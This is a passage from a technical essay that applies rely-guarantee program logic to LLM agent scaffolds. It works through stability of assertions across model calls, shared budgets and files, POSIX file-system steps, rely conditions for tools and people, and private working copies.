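The rule for basic commands requires p and q to be stable before anyone can use it. Wickerson and colleagues drop these two premises, keep the other two and put the operators into the conclusion:

```
R, G ⊢ {⌊p⌋} c {⌈q⌉}
```

One can therefore prove the command correct as if it ran alone, then strengthen the precondition and weaken the postcondition until both are stable.

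For the command that reads the balance, the sequential triple is {b ≥ 0} r := b {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0}. Under Up, the precondition is already stable and the postcondition becomes 0 ≤ r ≤ b. This is slightly stronger than the earlier proof's r ≤ b ∧ b ≥ 0, which allows r to be negative. The weaker result comes from stabilizing r = b and b ≥ 0 separately, which loses the connection between them. In general, the ceiling of a conjunction implies the conjunction of the ceilings, but the converse may not hold. Ceilings do distribute over disjunction. Floors distribute over conjunction but not always over disjunction, so one can safely split a conjunction when working out a precondition.

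The sequential triple for the subtraction is {0 ≤ a ≤ b} b := b − a {b ≥ 0}. The precondition is stable under Up. Its floor under Down is a = 0 ∧ b ≥ 0, which matches the earlier result for two budget scaffolds.

A natural repair is to read the balance again after the model call, with

```
if a ≤ b then b := b − a
```

where the test and the subtraction are separate steps. Wickerson and colleagues' rule for conditionals shows why this is not enough. Other writers may act after the test succeeds and before the branch begins, so the branch can assume only the ceiling of the test, along with whatever stable assertion held beforehand. Under Down, the ceiling of a ≤ b ∧ b ≥ 0 is just b ≥ 0. Any non-negative balance could be what remains of a much larger one that passed the test, so nothing connects *a* to *b* any longer. Reading the balance again shortens the dangerous gap from perhaps a minute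 to a millisecond, which makes overspending much rarer, but R* does not depend on how long the gap is.

A test can still leave something useful behind. Wickerson considers a branch that runs if x = 0 ∧ y = 0, where others may set x to any positive value but cannot change y. An earlier rule, by Joey Coleman, keeps only the part of the test that others cannot affect, y = 0. The ceiling gives x ≥ 0 ∧ y = 0, so the branch also starts with the information that x is not negative. (The calculation assumes that the whole test runs as one atomic step.)

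Working out floors and ceilings by hand soon becomes tedious. Amjad and Bornat (2009), in *Towards automatic stability analysis for rely-guarantee proofs*, describe a prototype that finds unstable assertions in a proof and repairs them. *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain* (2026) presents an analysis that generates rely conditions automatically, stabilizing each intermediate assertion by adding the states that other threads can reach from it.

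It needs to add only the states reachable in one step if R is transitive, meaning that any two successive permitted steps amount to a single permitted step. Down and Up are both transitive, but the rule that others may take at most 10 at a time is not. One step from 100 can reach 90 but not 80, so a program that stopped after one step would produce 90 ≤ b ≤ 100, which is unstable. The analysis therefore has a separate function for making relations transitive. Hayes and colleagues' result shows that checking whether an assertion is stable requires considering only one step for any R, but calculating a ceiling may require many.

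The notation also lets a tool postpone the calculation. According to Wickerson, the tool can write ⌈q⌉, continue the proof, and evaluate the expression later, or never if it abandons that branch. Stabilizing twice under the same R gives the same result as stabilizing once, so the tool can remove repeated stabilizations.

### Specifications that leave R open

So far we have assumed that whoever writes the proof knows R. Someone writing a reusable function usually does not, because the other writers to the shared state vary with where the function is installed. Wickerson and colleagues show that this causes difficulty even for a function f() that atomically adds 1 to a shared variable x.

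They give it two clients. The client g() calls f() when x = 3 and no other writer exists, and it needs x = 4 afterwards. The client h() starts with x = 5, runs two copies of f() in parallel and needs x ≥ 6. With X standing for a fixed number, the two proofs use these specifications:

```
for g(), no other writers:       {x = X}  f()  {x = X + 1}
for h(), others may raise x:     {x ≥ X}  f()  {x ≥ X + 1}
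```

Both are true, but neither follows from the other by the weakening rule, and no single ordinary specification implies both. The specification for g() gives the exact result but tolerates no other writers. The one for h() tolerates other writers that raise x but gives only a lower bound. (Two increments starting from 5 actually make 7, but proving that would take auxiliary variables.)

Their solution is to keep R as a parameter and leave the stabilizing to the client:

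```
for every suitable R:     R, G ⊢ {⌈x = X⌉}  f()  {⌈x = X + 1⌉}
```

Here G allows f() only to raise x. If R is empty, the ceilings disappear, leaving the specification for g(). If R allows others to raise x, the ceilings become x ≥ X and x ≥ X + 1, as h() requires. In a talk about the work, Wickerson and colleagues said that the technique is intended only to make proofs more modular, not to prove more programs correct.

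R is suitable if it *commutes* with the increment, meaning that stabilizing an assertion and then shifting it by 1 gives the same result as shifting it first and then stabilizing it. Wickerson gives an example of an unsuitable R, which only lets other writers change x from 2 to 3. With X = 2, the precondition ⌈x = 2⌉ is x = 2 ∨ x = 3, while the postcondition ⌈x = 3⌉ is just x = 3, because R allows no change from 3. But if another writer has already changed x to 3, f() makes it 4, so the specification is false.

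Suppose an account has an automatic top-up that refills it to 100 when it is empty and does nothing else. If a scaffold credits 20 to the account when it starts empty, the simple specification requires a final balance of exactly 20, but the top-up may run before the credit, leaving 120.

A more general specification is correct for every R. It stabilizes x = X to allow for writers that act before the increment, shifts the result by 1, and stabilizes again to allow for writers that act afterwards. In Wickerson's example, this correctly gives x = 3 ∨ x = 4.

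The supplier of an agent tool is in the same position as whoever wrote f(). Suppose the refund script's single step, b := b + d with d ≥ 0, becomes a tool that many scaffolds can call. One customer may have a single agent, another several processes that issue refunds, and a third a dozen agents spending from the account. A proof that assumes a single agent is useless to the other two customers, while one that covers only the dozen spending agents doesn't let the first customer conclude that the refund even arrived. If the supplier leaves R open, it can prove the tool correct once, and each customer works out the ceilings. In the table, B is a fixed non-negative number.

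| Other writers | Precondition, ⌈b = B⌉ | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| none | b = B | b = B + d |
| only add money (Up) | b ≥ B | b ≥ B + d |
| only spend, never below 0 (Down) | 0 ≤ b ≤ B | 0 ≤ b ≤ B + d |

The last row uses the general specification because Down does not commute with adding money. With B = 100 and d = 20, stabilizing first gives balances from 0 to 100, and adding 20 then gives 20 to 120. Adding first and then stabilizing gives 0 to 120. The general specification also leads to 0 ≤ b ≤ B + d here, so the simple one would have been correct. Commuting is therefore sufficient for the simple specification to be correct, but not necessary.

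### The cost of leaving R open

The general specification of f() already has two stabilizations in its postcondition, for a program with one command. If the program adds 1 twice, the postcondition has three, nested inside one another:

```
⌈ ⌈ ⌈x = X⌉[x − 1 / x] ⌉[x − 1 / x] ⌉
```

The brackets [x − 1 / x] mean "with x − 1 in place of x", the shift caused by one increment. In general, n commands can require n + 1 stabilizations, because other writers can act before, between and after them. Wickerson and colleagues admit that such a specification is about as complex as the program it describes, which removes much of the reason to have one.

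They therefore restrict R to relations that commute with the increment, which simplifies the postcondition of the double increment to ⌈x = X + 2⌉. This excludes some environments that might seem harmless. For example, a rely condition that only allows x to change from 1 to 2 does not commute with the increment, although the larger condition "others may raise x" does. A client in the excluded environment can still use the specification for the larger rely condition, through the weakening rule, but loses precision.

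Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory WickersonDoddsParkinson*, a separate formalization in Isabelle/HOL, derives the specifications for g() and h() from the parametric one and notes that the postcondition cannot be simplified for an arbitrary R. It also criticizes the version of the rules that Wickerson and colleagues give for programs with both shared and private memory. Under those rules, an atomic command ends in a ceiling but the next must start from a floor, so every step also needs the weakening rule.

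For a tool supplier, the number of atomic steps matters more than the number of lines of code. A refund that runs as a single database update needs at most two stabilizations. A tool that reads a file, edits three others and records the change in a log takes at least five steps and may need six or more stabilizations, which each customer must evaluate for its own set of writers. The supplier can shorten the specification by combining steps into one atomic operation, if the database or file system allows it, or by supporting only rely conditions under which the stabilizations collapse.

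## The proof rule for a model call with other writers active

The sequential proof of the budget program carries every fact about the balance unchanged across the model call, a := ?. When other writers are active, the proof can carry only what they cannot make false:

```
MODEL CALL:   R, G ⊢ {p}  a := model(r)  {⌈p⌉}
```

After the call, *a* may hold any value, and we still know only the ceiling of the precondition p about the shared state, which is the strongest stable assertion that p implies. No published source seems to state this rule for model calls. The derivation here combines the axiom for random assignment with the rules of Wickerson and colleagues.

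### Deriving the rule

The rule has three side conditions:

- p does not mention *a*. (If p includes a fact about the old value of *a*, drop that fact first, since the call overwrites it.)
- *a* is private, so other writers neither change it nor act on it.
- G allows the scaffold to change *a*.

Given these, the derivation takes four steps.

1. ⌈p⌉ does not mention *a*, so RANDOM ASSIGNMENT gives {⌈p⌉} a := ? {⌈p⌉} for a program running alone.
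2. The assignment changes only *a*, which G allows. The rule for basic commands, in its version with floors and ceilings, then gives R, G ⊢ {⌊⌈p⌉⌋} a := ? {⌈⌈p⌉⌉}.
3. ⌈p⌉ is already stable, so stabilizing it again changes nothing. This leaves R, G ⊢ {⌈p⌉} a := ? {⌈p⌉}.
4. p implies ⌈p⌉, so the weakening rule allows p as the precondition.

Step 1 depends on *a* being private. Suppose a monitoring script could see *a* and withdrew money only when *a* was above 50. If b were 100 before the call, the ceiling would be "b = 100, or a > 50 and b is lower", and a new answer of 10 could make that false.

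When no other writer exists, ⌈p⌉ is p, and the rule reduces to RANDOM ASSIGNMENT. If others may change the shared state in any way, only facts about private state survive, so r = b ∧ b ≥ 0 becomes r ≥ 0. Under Up, where others only add money, the same assertion becomes 0 ≤ r ≤ b, which replaces the faulty line of the sequential proof.

The tool layer usually also restricts the answer. If the scaffold continues only when *a* and *r* pass some test T, the postcondition becomes T ∧ ⌈p⌉. Other writers cannot affect T, because T depends only on private data. In the budget program, a ≥ 0 and a ≤ r are both such tests.

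### A call of any length

A real call takes more than one step. The scaffold sends a request, waits, and may receive the answer in hundreds of pieces, and others can write to the shared state between any two of these events. *Handling expression evaluation under interference* (Hayes, Jones and Meinicke, 2024) represents waiting by a command, *idle*, that takes finitely many steps and changes nothing while the environment continues to run. The paper proves that a stable assertion that holds before *idle* also holds after it, so the rule's postcondition stays the same if the scaffold waits before and after the answer arrives. Receiving an answer in pieces is a loop that appends each piece to a private buffer, and the loop preserves ⌈p⌉ because every pass does.

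A scaffold can also make several model calls at once. Each call changes only its own result variable, so the parallel rule extends the other calls' rely conditions only with changes to that variable. If p mentions none of the result variables, its ceiling stays the same, so making more calls at once loses no additional knowledge of the shared state.

The rule has no term for the call's duration because R* already allows any number of environment steps. Latency affects only how often interference occurs. Suppose another writer changes the balance at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. A change would occur during just under 10% of one-minute calls, but during only about one in 60,000 ten-millisecond calls. A faster model makes the bug harder to reproduce in testing, but it doesn't make the proof valid.

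A time limit on the call helps only if the rely condition refers to time. If others may withdraw at most 10 in any one minute, and the subtraction finishes within a minute of the read, then r − 10 ≤ b still holds at the subtraction. This proof needs a clock in its state, as well as the auxiliary variable that any limit on total withdrawals requires.

### Reading, calling and writing as one action

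Treating the whole budget program, from the read to the subtraction, as a single basic command c is a dangerous shortcut. Let Down be the condition that others may lower the balance but never below 0, and let it serve as both the rely and the guarantee condition. The sequential proof shows {b ≥ 0} c {b ≥ 0}, the assertion b ≥ 0 is stable under Down, and c either leaves the balance alone or lowers it to a non-negative value. These are all the premises of the rule for basic commands. Since the guarantee is contained in the rely condition, the shortcut would then permit any number of copies to run in parallel.

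That "proves" a false claim, since two copies took the balance to −20 in the first section. The calculations are correct, but c is wrongly treated as basic. A basic command must run in one atomic step, and c does not. A proof checker would not detect this mistake, because it takes the list of atomic steps as given. Somebody has to compare that list with what the scaffold and the database actually do.

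*Constructing a Tractable Reasoning Framework upon a Fine-Grained Structural Operational Semantics* (Coleman, 2008) gives an example in which the possible outcomes depend on what counts as a single step. The variable *x* starts at 1, one process adds 1 to it twice, and another runs x := x + x + x. If each process runs as one step, *x* ends at 5 or 9. If each assignment is a step, it can also end at 7. If every read of *x* is a separate step, it can end at any whole number from 3 to 9. A proof that assumes steps larger than the real ones omits some possible outcomes.

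Coleman's language has a construct that makes a block behave as one step. The proof of the block may assume that no other process interferes, because the block restarts if another process has changed the data it uses. His general rule for the construct does not guarantee that the block ever finishes. If the block contained a model call, each restart would repeat the call.

### The snapshot, the current state and their agreement

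In the first section's coding example, one agent's prompt contains a copy of `utils.py`, and another agent can edit the original during the model call. Such an edit can make some facts about these files false and leave others true.

| Assertion before the call | What remains if others only add functions | What remains if others edit freely |
|---|---|---|
| The copy defines `f_A` | all of it | all of it |
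| `utils.py` defines `f_A` | all of it | nothing |
| The copy and `utils.py` are identical | every function in the copy is also in `utils.py` | nothing |

An assertion about the snapshot is stable whatever other writers do, because the snapshot is private. An assertion about the current shared state has to be stabilized, and the result depends on the rely condition. An assertion that the snapshot matches the current state is usually unstable, because a single edit to the shared state breaks it.

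The agent's new file, `main.py`, will work only if `utils.py` itself defines `f_A`, but the model was given only the copy. The proof therefore needs a relation between the copy and the original that stays true through the call, such as "every function in the copy is also in `utils.py`". The corresponding relation in the budget program is r ≤ b. Neither proof requires an exact match, which rarely lasts.

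The snapshot is stable only if the scaffold keeps it private. If the prompt contains a file's path instead of its text, there is no snapshot, and the scaffold reads the file's current contents when the model asks to open it. If the scaffold stores the conversation where other agents can edit it, the snapshot is shared state.

### Snapshots assembled from several reads

So far the snapshot has come from one read, so it was accurate at one moment. A prompt that combines several files, each read separately, may not match the files as they were at any moment. Suppose a script updates files A and B from version 1 to version 2, always A first. The pair goes through the versions (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). If a scaffold copies A before the script runs and B after it finishes, the prompt contains the pair (1, 2), which never existed, although each copy was accurate when the scaffold made it.

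This is worse than an ordinary stale snapshot, because the copies can pass a test that every real state would have failed. Suppose the budget is split between two accounts holding 100 and 0, and other writers can only move money between them, so the total is always 100. The scaffold reads 100 from the first account, another writer moves the money to the second, and the scaffold reads 100 there too. A payment of 150 passes a check against the copies because they add up to 200.

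The same problem arises when an expression reads a shared variable twice. For example, x + x can be odd, and Coleman notes that even x < x can be true. A prompt template can be treated as an expression whose variables are files and database rows. Copying each of them into a private variable first does not help. Hayes and colleagues say that temporary variables expose the problem in expressions but do not solve it.

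Coleman's rule for loops avoids the problem by applying Owicki and Gries's restriction to the part of the loop's test that other processes can affect. That part may read only one changeable variable, and only once. Similarly, if nine of the ten files in a prompt cannot change while the scaffold assembles the prompt, and the scaffold reads the tenth file once, the whole snapshot matches the state at the moment of that read.

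Hayes and colleagues define a broader condition. An expression is *single-reference* under a rely condition if evaluating it always gives the value it had in some single state during the evaluation. Its variables may change as long as the changes do not affect the result. For example, *v* mod 5 qualifies if other writers only add 5 to *v*. Likewise, if a prompt lists only the names of the functions in several files, other writers can edit the function bodies without changing the prompt.

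A snapshot that fails this condition may still support a proof based on what each read establishes separately. Hayes and colleagues consider the test v ≤ w when others never raise *v* and never lower *w*. If the program reads *v* as k₁, then v ≤ k₁ from that moment on, and if it reads *w* as k₂, then k₂ ≤ w from that moment on. If k₁ ≤ k₂, then v ≤ w after both reads, however far apart they were. A scaffold can therefore safely check that a balance covers the total of unpaid invoices if others can only raise the balance and only reduce the total.

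The order of the reads can also matter. In the two-file example, versions only go up and B is never ahead of A. If the scaffold copies B first, the version of that copy is at most the current version of A, and this fact is stable. When the scaffold then copies A, that copy is at least as new as the copy of B, which rules out the impossible pair (1, 2). Copying A first does not rule it out. Copying B first works only while there are two versions, because with a third the scaffold could copy B at version 1 and A at version 3, another pair that never existed. It also fails if the scaffold loads the files in parallel, because the order is then not fixed.

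### The loop around the call

An agent usually calls its model many times. This version of the budget scaffold reads the balance once and then keeps track of its own allowance, *r*:

```
r := b;  done := false
while not done do
    a, done := model(r)
    if a ≤ r then
        b := b − a
        r := r − a
```

The model's answer can now also set a private flag, *done*, to stop the agent. Under Up, the loop invariant is 0 ≤ r ≤ b. The invariant is stable and doesn't contain *a* or *done*, so the model call preserves it. If 0 ≤ a ≤ r, then 0 ≤ r − a ≤ b holds after the first subtraction. This condition is also stable, and the second subtraction restores the invariant.

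Without the last line, a payment of 70 from 100 would leave b at 30 and r at 100. On the next pass, a payment of 60 would satisfy a ≤ r and take the balance to −30. This could happen with no other writer involved, because an agent's own writes also make its snapshot stale. Reading the balance again at the start of every pass would also restore the invariant, and it would let the agent spend any refunds that had arrived.

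*Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* lists four ways in which other writers can invalidate the sequential rule for loops. They can make the invariant false, undo the loop's progress toward termination, or change the outcome of the loop's test, either before the body starts or after the loop has ended. Here they cannot change the test's outcome, because *done* is private, but they can if an agent works until all tests pass or no support tickets remain open. When such a loop ends, the proof can use only the ceiling of the exit condition, because someone may, for example, open a new ticket before the agent reports that there are none.

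The loop rule of Wickerson and colleagues covers loops that run at least once, so the proof of the body already establishes that the invariant is stable, and no separate check is needed. They point out that a loop that might end before its first pass would need its own stability check. An agent runs such a loop if it can find its task already finished.

Proving that the loop ends requires a quantity that falls on every pass and that other writers cannot raise. A private count of the turns left works, but the number of open tickets works only if nobody can open new ones. *Reasoning about concurrent loops* also allows a pass that does not lower the quantity, if the loop is then certain to stop. In its example, a process tries to bring a shared number down to a given limit. If another process lowers the number past the limit first, the attempt fails, but the next test ends the loop. Similarly,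 an agent's loop can end because a colleague has closed the last ticket. Each model call must also return, so the scaffold needs a timeout.

A postcondition for the whole loop may compare the final state with the initial one. According to the same paper, such a relation must *tolerate* the rely condition, meaning that it still holds if permitted steps come before or after the program's own. For example, if the rely condition permits refunds, the postcondition can require that the balance fell by at most what this agent spent, but not by exactly that amount.

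### Oracles for the model's answers

The LLMbda calculus, mentioned in the first section, treats model calls in more detail. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, represent the model by an oracle, a function that takes the number of the call and the conversation so far and returns a response. Once the oracle is fixed, the interpreter is a deterministic function. They prove that the outcomes have the same distribution whether one samples each response as the program runs or first draws an entire oracle at random, with each response drawn independently from the model's distribution, and then runs the interpreter.

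Treating the return value as arbitrary means a proof must hold for every oracle. Using a probability distribution over oracles would also allow claims about how likely an outcome is, but would require knowing the model's distribution.

The oracle receives the conversation but not the shared state, which suits a model that is given only a snapshot. However, the case study has no other writers. Garby and colleagues test an agent on banking tasks and implement its tools as functions that take the state of the simulated world and return a new one, so nothing can change that state during a model call. They consider this acceptable because the agent cannot tell the simulated state from real side effects, but that is true only while the agent is the only writer.

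One way to extend the calculus would be to add a second oracle that chooses which steps in R the environment takes between the program's own steps. Proving the guarantee and the postcondition for every pair of oracles would then establish the rely-guarantee judgement.

### A deterministic or competent model

The sequential proof still fails if we assume, as Khan's formal model does, that the model is deterministic, so the same conversation always produces the same answer. Then *a* is a fixed function of *r*, and the proof can keep this fact because both variables are private. But a model that answers 70 when the prompt shows 100 will do so even if someone has just spent 50. If the scaffold later finds its inputs unchanged, determinism implies that a new call would return the same answer, but this adds little to a safety proof that already covers every answer. For Garby and colleagues, determinism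 only simplifies the proof task by reducing their probabilistic security property to the standard one for deterministic programs.

A competent model might never propose to spend more than the balance in its prompt. The proof would then have a ≤ r without a test, but it would still need r ≤ b. The scaffold can test a ≤ r instead of trusting the model, and it can do the same for any condition that it can check from the prompt and the answer. If other writers may spend up to 50 in total before the subtraction, the scaffold can test a ≤ r − 50 instead of relying on the model to leave 50 in the account.

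Assuming that the model is competent adds more to a proof when no quick test can check its output. For example, we might assume that a model given accurate source files writes a correct `main.py`. The result would then be correct for the copies in the prompt, but to apply it to the current files, we would also need the copies and the files to still agree to some extent after the call. If the copies came from several reads, the assumption may not apply at all, because the prompt might contain version 1 of A and version 2 of B, which never existed together.

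## Writing rely conditions for agents, tools and humans

The rule for model calls works for any R, so the value of a proof depends on which R is chosen. If R omits a change that some writer makes, the proof doesn't apply to the actual system. If R permits far more than the writers do, few useful assertions are stable. Up and Down were enough for a single number, but agents mostly share files, and the other writers include build scripts and people.

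### Five useful forms

In the table, *f* is a file's content, *v* is its version number and I is a condition on the shared state. A prime again marks the value after an environment step. The scaffold keeps private copies of the content (*c*) and version number (*u*) from a single atomic read, and no other writer changes these copies.

| Rely condition | Formula | File example | Stable assertions |
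|---|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | f′ = f | a licence text | anything about *f*, including c = f |
| The log only grows | log is a prefix of log′ | a record of deployments | "entry 17 is a rollback"; "my copy is a prefix of the log" |
| Content changes only when the version rises | v ≤ v′ ∧ (v′ = v ⇒ f′ = f) | a wiki page with a revision number | u ≤ v ∧ (u = v ⇒ c = f) |
| The file is unchanged while I hold its lock | lock = me ⇒ (lock′ = me ∧ f′ = f) | a document checked out for editing | lock = me ∧ c = f |
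| An invariant is preserved | I ⇒ I′ | a configuration file that always parses | I |

If writers can only append to a log, a claim that it contains a particular entry stays true. But a new entry can at any moment make false a claim that depends on what the log lacks, such as "nobody has approved the release" or "the last entry is a rollback".

The version form allows any amount of editing, so its stable assertion is conditional. To see that it is stable, suppose u = v′ after some permitted step. Since u ≤ v ≤ v′, the number did not change, so the content did not change either, and c = f still holds. The scaffold's copy may become out of date during the model call, but the scaffold can check this later by comparing u with v. The writer must change the number and the content in the same atomic step. If it saves the text and raises the number in separate steps, in either order, the step that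 saves the text changes f but not v, which R forbids.

The lock form includes lock′ = me because a lock gives no protection if others can take it away. A lock that expires during a long model call violates this clause, even if every other agent behaves correctly.

Preserving an invariant I is by far the weakest of the five. If it is the only restriction on other writers, the only stable assertions about the shared state are I, "true" and "false". Other writers can move from any state where I holds to any other such state, so a stable assertion that is true in one of them is true in all of them. They can move from a state where I fails to any state at all, so a stable assertion that is true there is true everywhere. If I is "the configuration file parses", an agent that read the file a minute ago knows that it still parses, but nothing about its current settings.

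If every writer obeys two clauses, R is their conjunction, as with a log that only grows and whose entries are always valid. If different writers obey different clauses, R is the union of those clauses, which can be much weaker. For example, if one process appends to a log and another empties it, no entry in the log is stable.

A relation also permits every change it does not exclude, so v ≤ v′ alone lets others rewrite every other file on the disk. In *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007) regard this as a serious weakness of rely-guarantee specifications, which have to describe the entire state. Vafeiadis and Parkinson instead list the permitted *actions*. An action P ⇝ Q replaces a part of the shared state that satisfies P with a part that satisfies Q, and leaves the rest unchanged. The rely condition then allows any number of the listed actions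 in any order, and any part of the state that no action mentions stays the same.

### Parallel agents

The list of actions suits agents, because a tool layer is already a list of permitted operations. Suppose that another agent's tool layer offers three kinds of write:

```
append:   the log                     ⇝  the log plus one line
create:   no file at notes/n          ⇝  a file at notes/n
revise:   page f with revision v      ⇝  any page with revision v + 1
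```

Vafeiadis and Parkinson prove that an assertion is stable under a set of actions exactly when it is stable under each action, so each assertion needs three checks, one for each action. "The licence text matches my copy" passes all three, although no clause mentions the licence. "There is no note about the outage" fails the second. If the supplier adds a tool for deleting pages, every assertion in the proof needs one more check, but the earlier checks remain valid.

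R must cover everything the tool layer would carry out, including writes unrelated to the other agent's task, because that agent's model can return anything. If someone asks the agent to correct the spelling in a manual and gives it a tool that can overwrite any file, R must allow it to overwrite any file.

For the same reason, instructions in a prompt add nothing to R. Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Code's agent teams, which run several coding agents at once, prompt the agents to work on separate sets of files. This probably prevents many collisions, but a proof that treats the model's answer as arbitrary can assume this separation only if the tool layer refuses writes outside each agent's set.

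A tool call may also change more than its arguments indicate. In Kubernetes, submitting a new configuration for one object can trigger control loops that change others. Lyu and colleagues therefore require whoever registers a tool to declare which objects it reads and writes. If the declaration leaves out objects that the tool writes, any R based on it will be too narrow.

### Formatters, builds and sync processes

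Conventional tools are more predictable than agents, but one run may touch a thousand files. A code formatter, for example, might satisfy

```
parse(f′) = parse(f)     for every source file f
```

where parse(f) is the program's syntax tree, which ignores spacing and line breaks. Under this condition, "`utils.py` defines `f_A`" is stable, but "`f_A` begins on line 40" is not. An agent that edits by line number therefore needs a stronger rely condition than one that edits by function name. The clause also depends on the formatter's settings, since many formatters can delete unused imports, which changes the tree.

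A build usually writes only to its own directory, so its clause in the rely condition is f′ = f for every file f outside `build/`. Nothing inside `build/` is stable, so if an agent needs last night's test report, the scaffold should copy it out of the directory before a new build deletes it.

A sync process brings in writes from other machines, so its guarantee can be no stronger than those of the writers on those machines, and it may be weaker. Suppose people on two laptops append different lines to copies of the same log, and the sync process resolves the conflict by keeping the newer file. The laptop with the older file then loses the lines appended there, even though both people only appended.

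### File-system calls that take several steps

R describes single atomic steps, but one file-system call may consist of several. *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems* (Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and colleagues, 2018) formalizes how files behave under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems. POSIX lists the call `unlink`, which deletes a file's name from a directory, as atomic, but this applies only to the deletion itself. The call first follows the path, looking up each directory in a separate atomic step, and other programs can act between the lookups.

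According to Ntzik and colleagues, a call can succeed even if the path it received never existed. Suppose an agent asks to delete `/work/draft/notes.md`, which doesn't exist. The call locates the directory `draft`, but before it looks for the file, a person renames the directory to `final` and saves a new `notes.md` in it. The call continues in the directory it already located and deletes the new file. Nobody asked to delete `/work/final/notes.md`, and checking the requested path in the tool layer would not have revealed a problem.

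Calls that take two paths are worse, such as `link`, which gives a file a second name, because the standard lets the two series of lookups run in any order or interleave. Under POSIX, each read or write of a file's contents should be atomic, but Ntzik and colleagues note that some file systems do not comply. On ext2, an older Linux file system, a large write happens one memory page at a time, so a reader can see a mix of old and new text.

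A rely condition for files should list the steps inside each call. Many programs save a document by emptying the file and then writing the new text. An invariant such as "the configuration file always parses" may hold before and after such a save but fail during it. The program can preserve the invariant by writing the new text to a temporary file and then renaming it over the old one, because the rename changes which file the name refers to in a single step.

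### Lock files and the public namespace

The lock form in the table needs a way to record who holds the lock, often a lock file. The lock is taken if a file exists at an agreed path, such as `/tmp/.X0-lock`, and free otherwise. A program takes the lock by creating the file with an option that makes the call fail if the file already exists, and releases it by deleting the file.

Ntzik and colleagues first prove this correct on the assumption that every program uses the file system only through the lock operations. That is unrealistic, so they replace the assumption with two conditions on all other programs:

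- the directories on the path to the lock file stay as they are;
- only the lock operations create or delete the lock file.

They call such conditions *context invariants*. The lock code cannot enforce them, so the programs around it must be proved to preserve them, as with a rely condition. Renaming the directory breaks the first, since another program could then recreate the old path and take what should be the same lock while the original holder still has it. An agent that deletes old lock files to tidy up breaks the second.

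These conditions are necessary because a file system is a public namespace, as Ntzik and colleagues call it. In their model of memory, a thread can safely use only the addresses it has allocated or received. In a file system, however, any process can by default reach any path, even one that does not exist yet. Access permissions separate groups of processes with different privileges, so they do not protect two agents running under the same user account from each other.

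### People and physical components

A person with a file browser can revert, rename or delete almost anything, and each of these breaks the rely condition "only grows". Reverting a log to yesterday's version removes today's entries. Renaming it leaves nothing at the old path. Saving from an editor window that has been open since the morning can accidentally remove entries added since then.

Some clauses can still hold if they refer to something that people's tools cannot undo. A clause about a version number fails if the number is a line at the top of the file, because a revert restores the old number along with the old text. The clause holds if the storage system assigns the number, since the restored text then gets a new one, although deleting the page and creating it again may still restart the count at 1. Similarly, reverting a commit in the version-control system Git undoes the earlier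 change by adding a new commit, so the history still grows. However, a forced push, which replaces the branch on the server, can remove commits from the history.

No tool layer limits what people do, so the rely condition has to come from asking them. The closest precedent is in control engineering, where Burns, Hayes and Jones (2019), in *Deriving specifications of control programs for cyber physical systems*, use rely conditions for the physical parts of a system, such as sensors and motors. They argue that a complete model of these parts is usually impractical, and that it is more realistic to record assumptions about them and review these with the client. A complete model of an accountant is impractical too, but a team can write down "accounts staff only add money while agents are running" and show it to her. If she says that she corrects mistaken refunds every Friday, the team learns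 that the clause is false before the first overdraft.

Physical quantities often change at a limited rate, whereas there is no comparable limit on how fast an accountant can empty an account. Burns and colleagues treat a sensor reading *S* as accurate to *S* ± *a*, where *a* is the most that the quantity can change within the time precision of the reading. The same reasoning covers a model call with a time limit. If a room's temperature changes by at most 0.1 degrees a minute and the call takes at most five minutes, a reading of 20 degrees still implies a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees when the answer arrives.

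People will sometimes break the rely condition even after agreeing to it, and the judgement then implies nothing about the rest of the run. Burns and colleagues handle failing components by layering rely conditions. If a strong condition holds, the system does everything it should. If only a weaker one holds, it does perhaps only the safety-critical parts, and if only a still weaker one holds, it just stops safely.

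The budget program already has two layers. Let *Any* be the rely condition that others may set the balance to anything but do not touch *r* or *a*. We again assume that the tool layer refuses negative amounts. Then both of these judgements hold:

```
Up,   b′ = b ∨ 0 ≤ b′ ≤ b        ⊢  {b ≥ 0}  budget program  {b ≥ 0}
Any,  b′ = b ∨ b − r ≤ b′ ≤ b    ⊢  {true}   budget program  {true}
```

The second guarantee limits each payment to *r*, the balance that the scaffold read. Its proof needs only 0 ≤ a ≤ r, which is stable because both variables are private. If the accountant empties the account during the model call, the first judgement no longer applies, but the second still applies to the whole run. A scaffold that read 100 can then overdraw the account by at most 100. The run that ended at −20 in the first section satisfied the second judgement throughout.

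An agent that edits a wiki page could have three layers of rely conditions. If nobody else edits the page, the agent's text appears in it. If people edit the page but every edit raises the revision number, the agent never overwrites an edit it has not seen, though it may fail to publish its text. If people also rename or delete the page, the agent leaves its text in a new file and stops.

### Private working copies

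A scaffold can give each agent its own copy of a shared file instead of limiting what others write to it. Vafeiadis and Parkinson provide the logic for this in RGSep, which combines rely-guarantee reasoning with separation logic. RGSep divides the state into a shared part, which all threads can access, and a local part for each thread. Assertions about local state are always stable, so only those about shared state need checking against R.

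Their parallel rule is the usual one, except that p₁ ∗ p₂ replaces p₁ ∧ p₂ in the precondition, and the postcondition changes in the same way. p₁ ∗ p₂ means that the local state splits into two non-overlapping parts, with p₁ true of one and p₂ true of the other. Both assertions may still refer to the same shared state. If there is no shared state, neither program needs a rely condition.

Two budget scaffolds can run together on this basis if each gets its own balance of 50 out of the 100. Each balance is then local, r = b is stable again, and even the original sequential proof is valid. However, one agent may have to refuse a payment of 60 while the other never spends its 50.

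For code, the local state is a separate copy of the repository. Lyu and colleagues list several systems that give each agent such a copy and merge the copies afterwards. (The copy is local only if other writers really cannot reach it. Two directories on one disk are both in the public namespace, so the proof needs either a sandbox that keeps others out or a rely condition under which they stay out.)

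The boundary between local and shared state can move while the programs run, which Vafeiadis and Parkinson call *ownership transfer*. In their lock example, taking the lock moves the protected data from the shared state to the thread, and releasing the lock moves it back. A merge also moves local data into the shared state, but the main repository was never locked. The agent started from some version *c* of main, and others may have changed main in any way that R permits before the merge. The assertion *c* = main was true when the agent made its copy, but it needed to be stable for as long as the agent worked.

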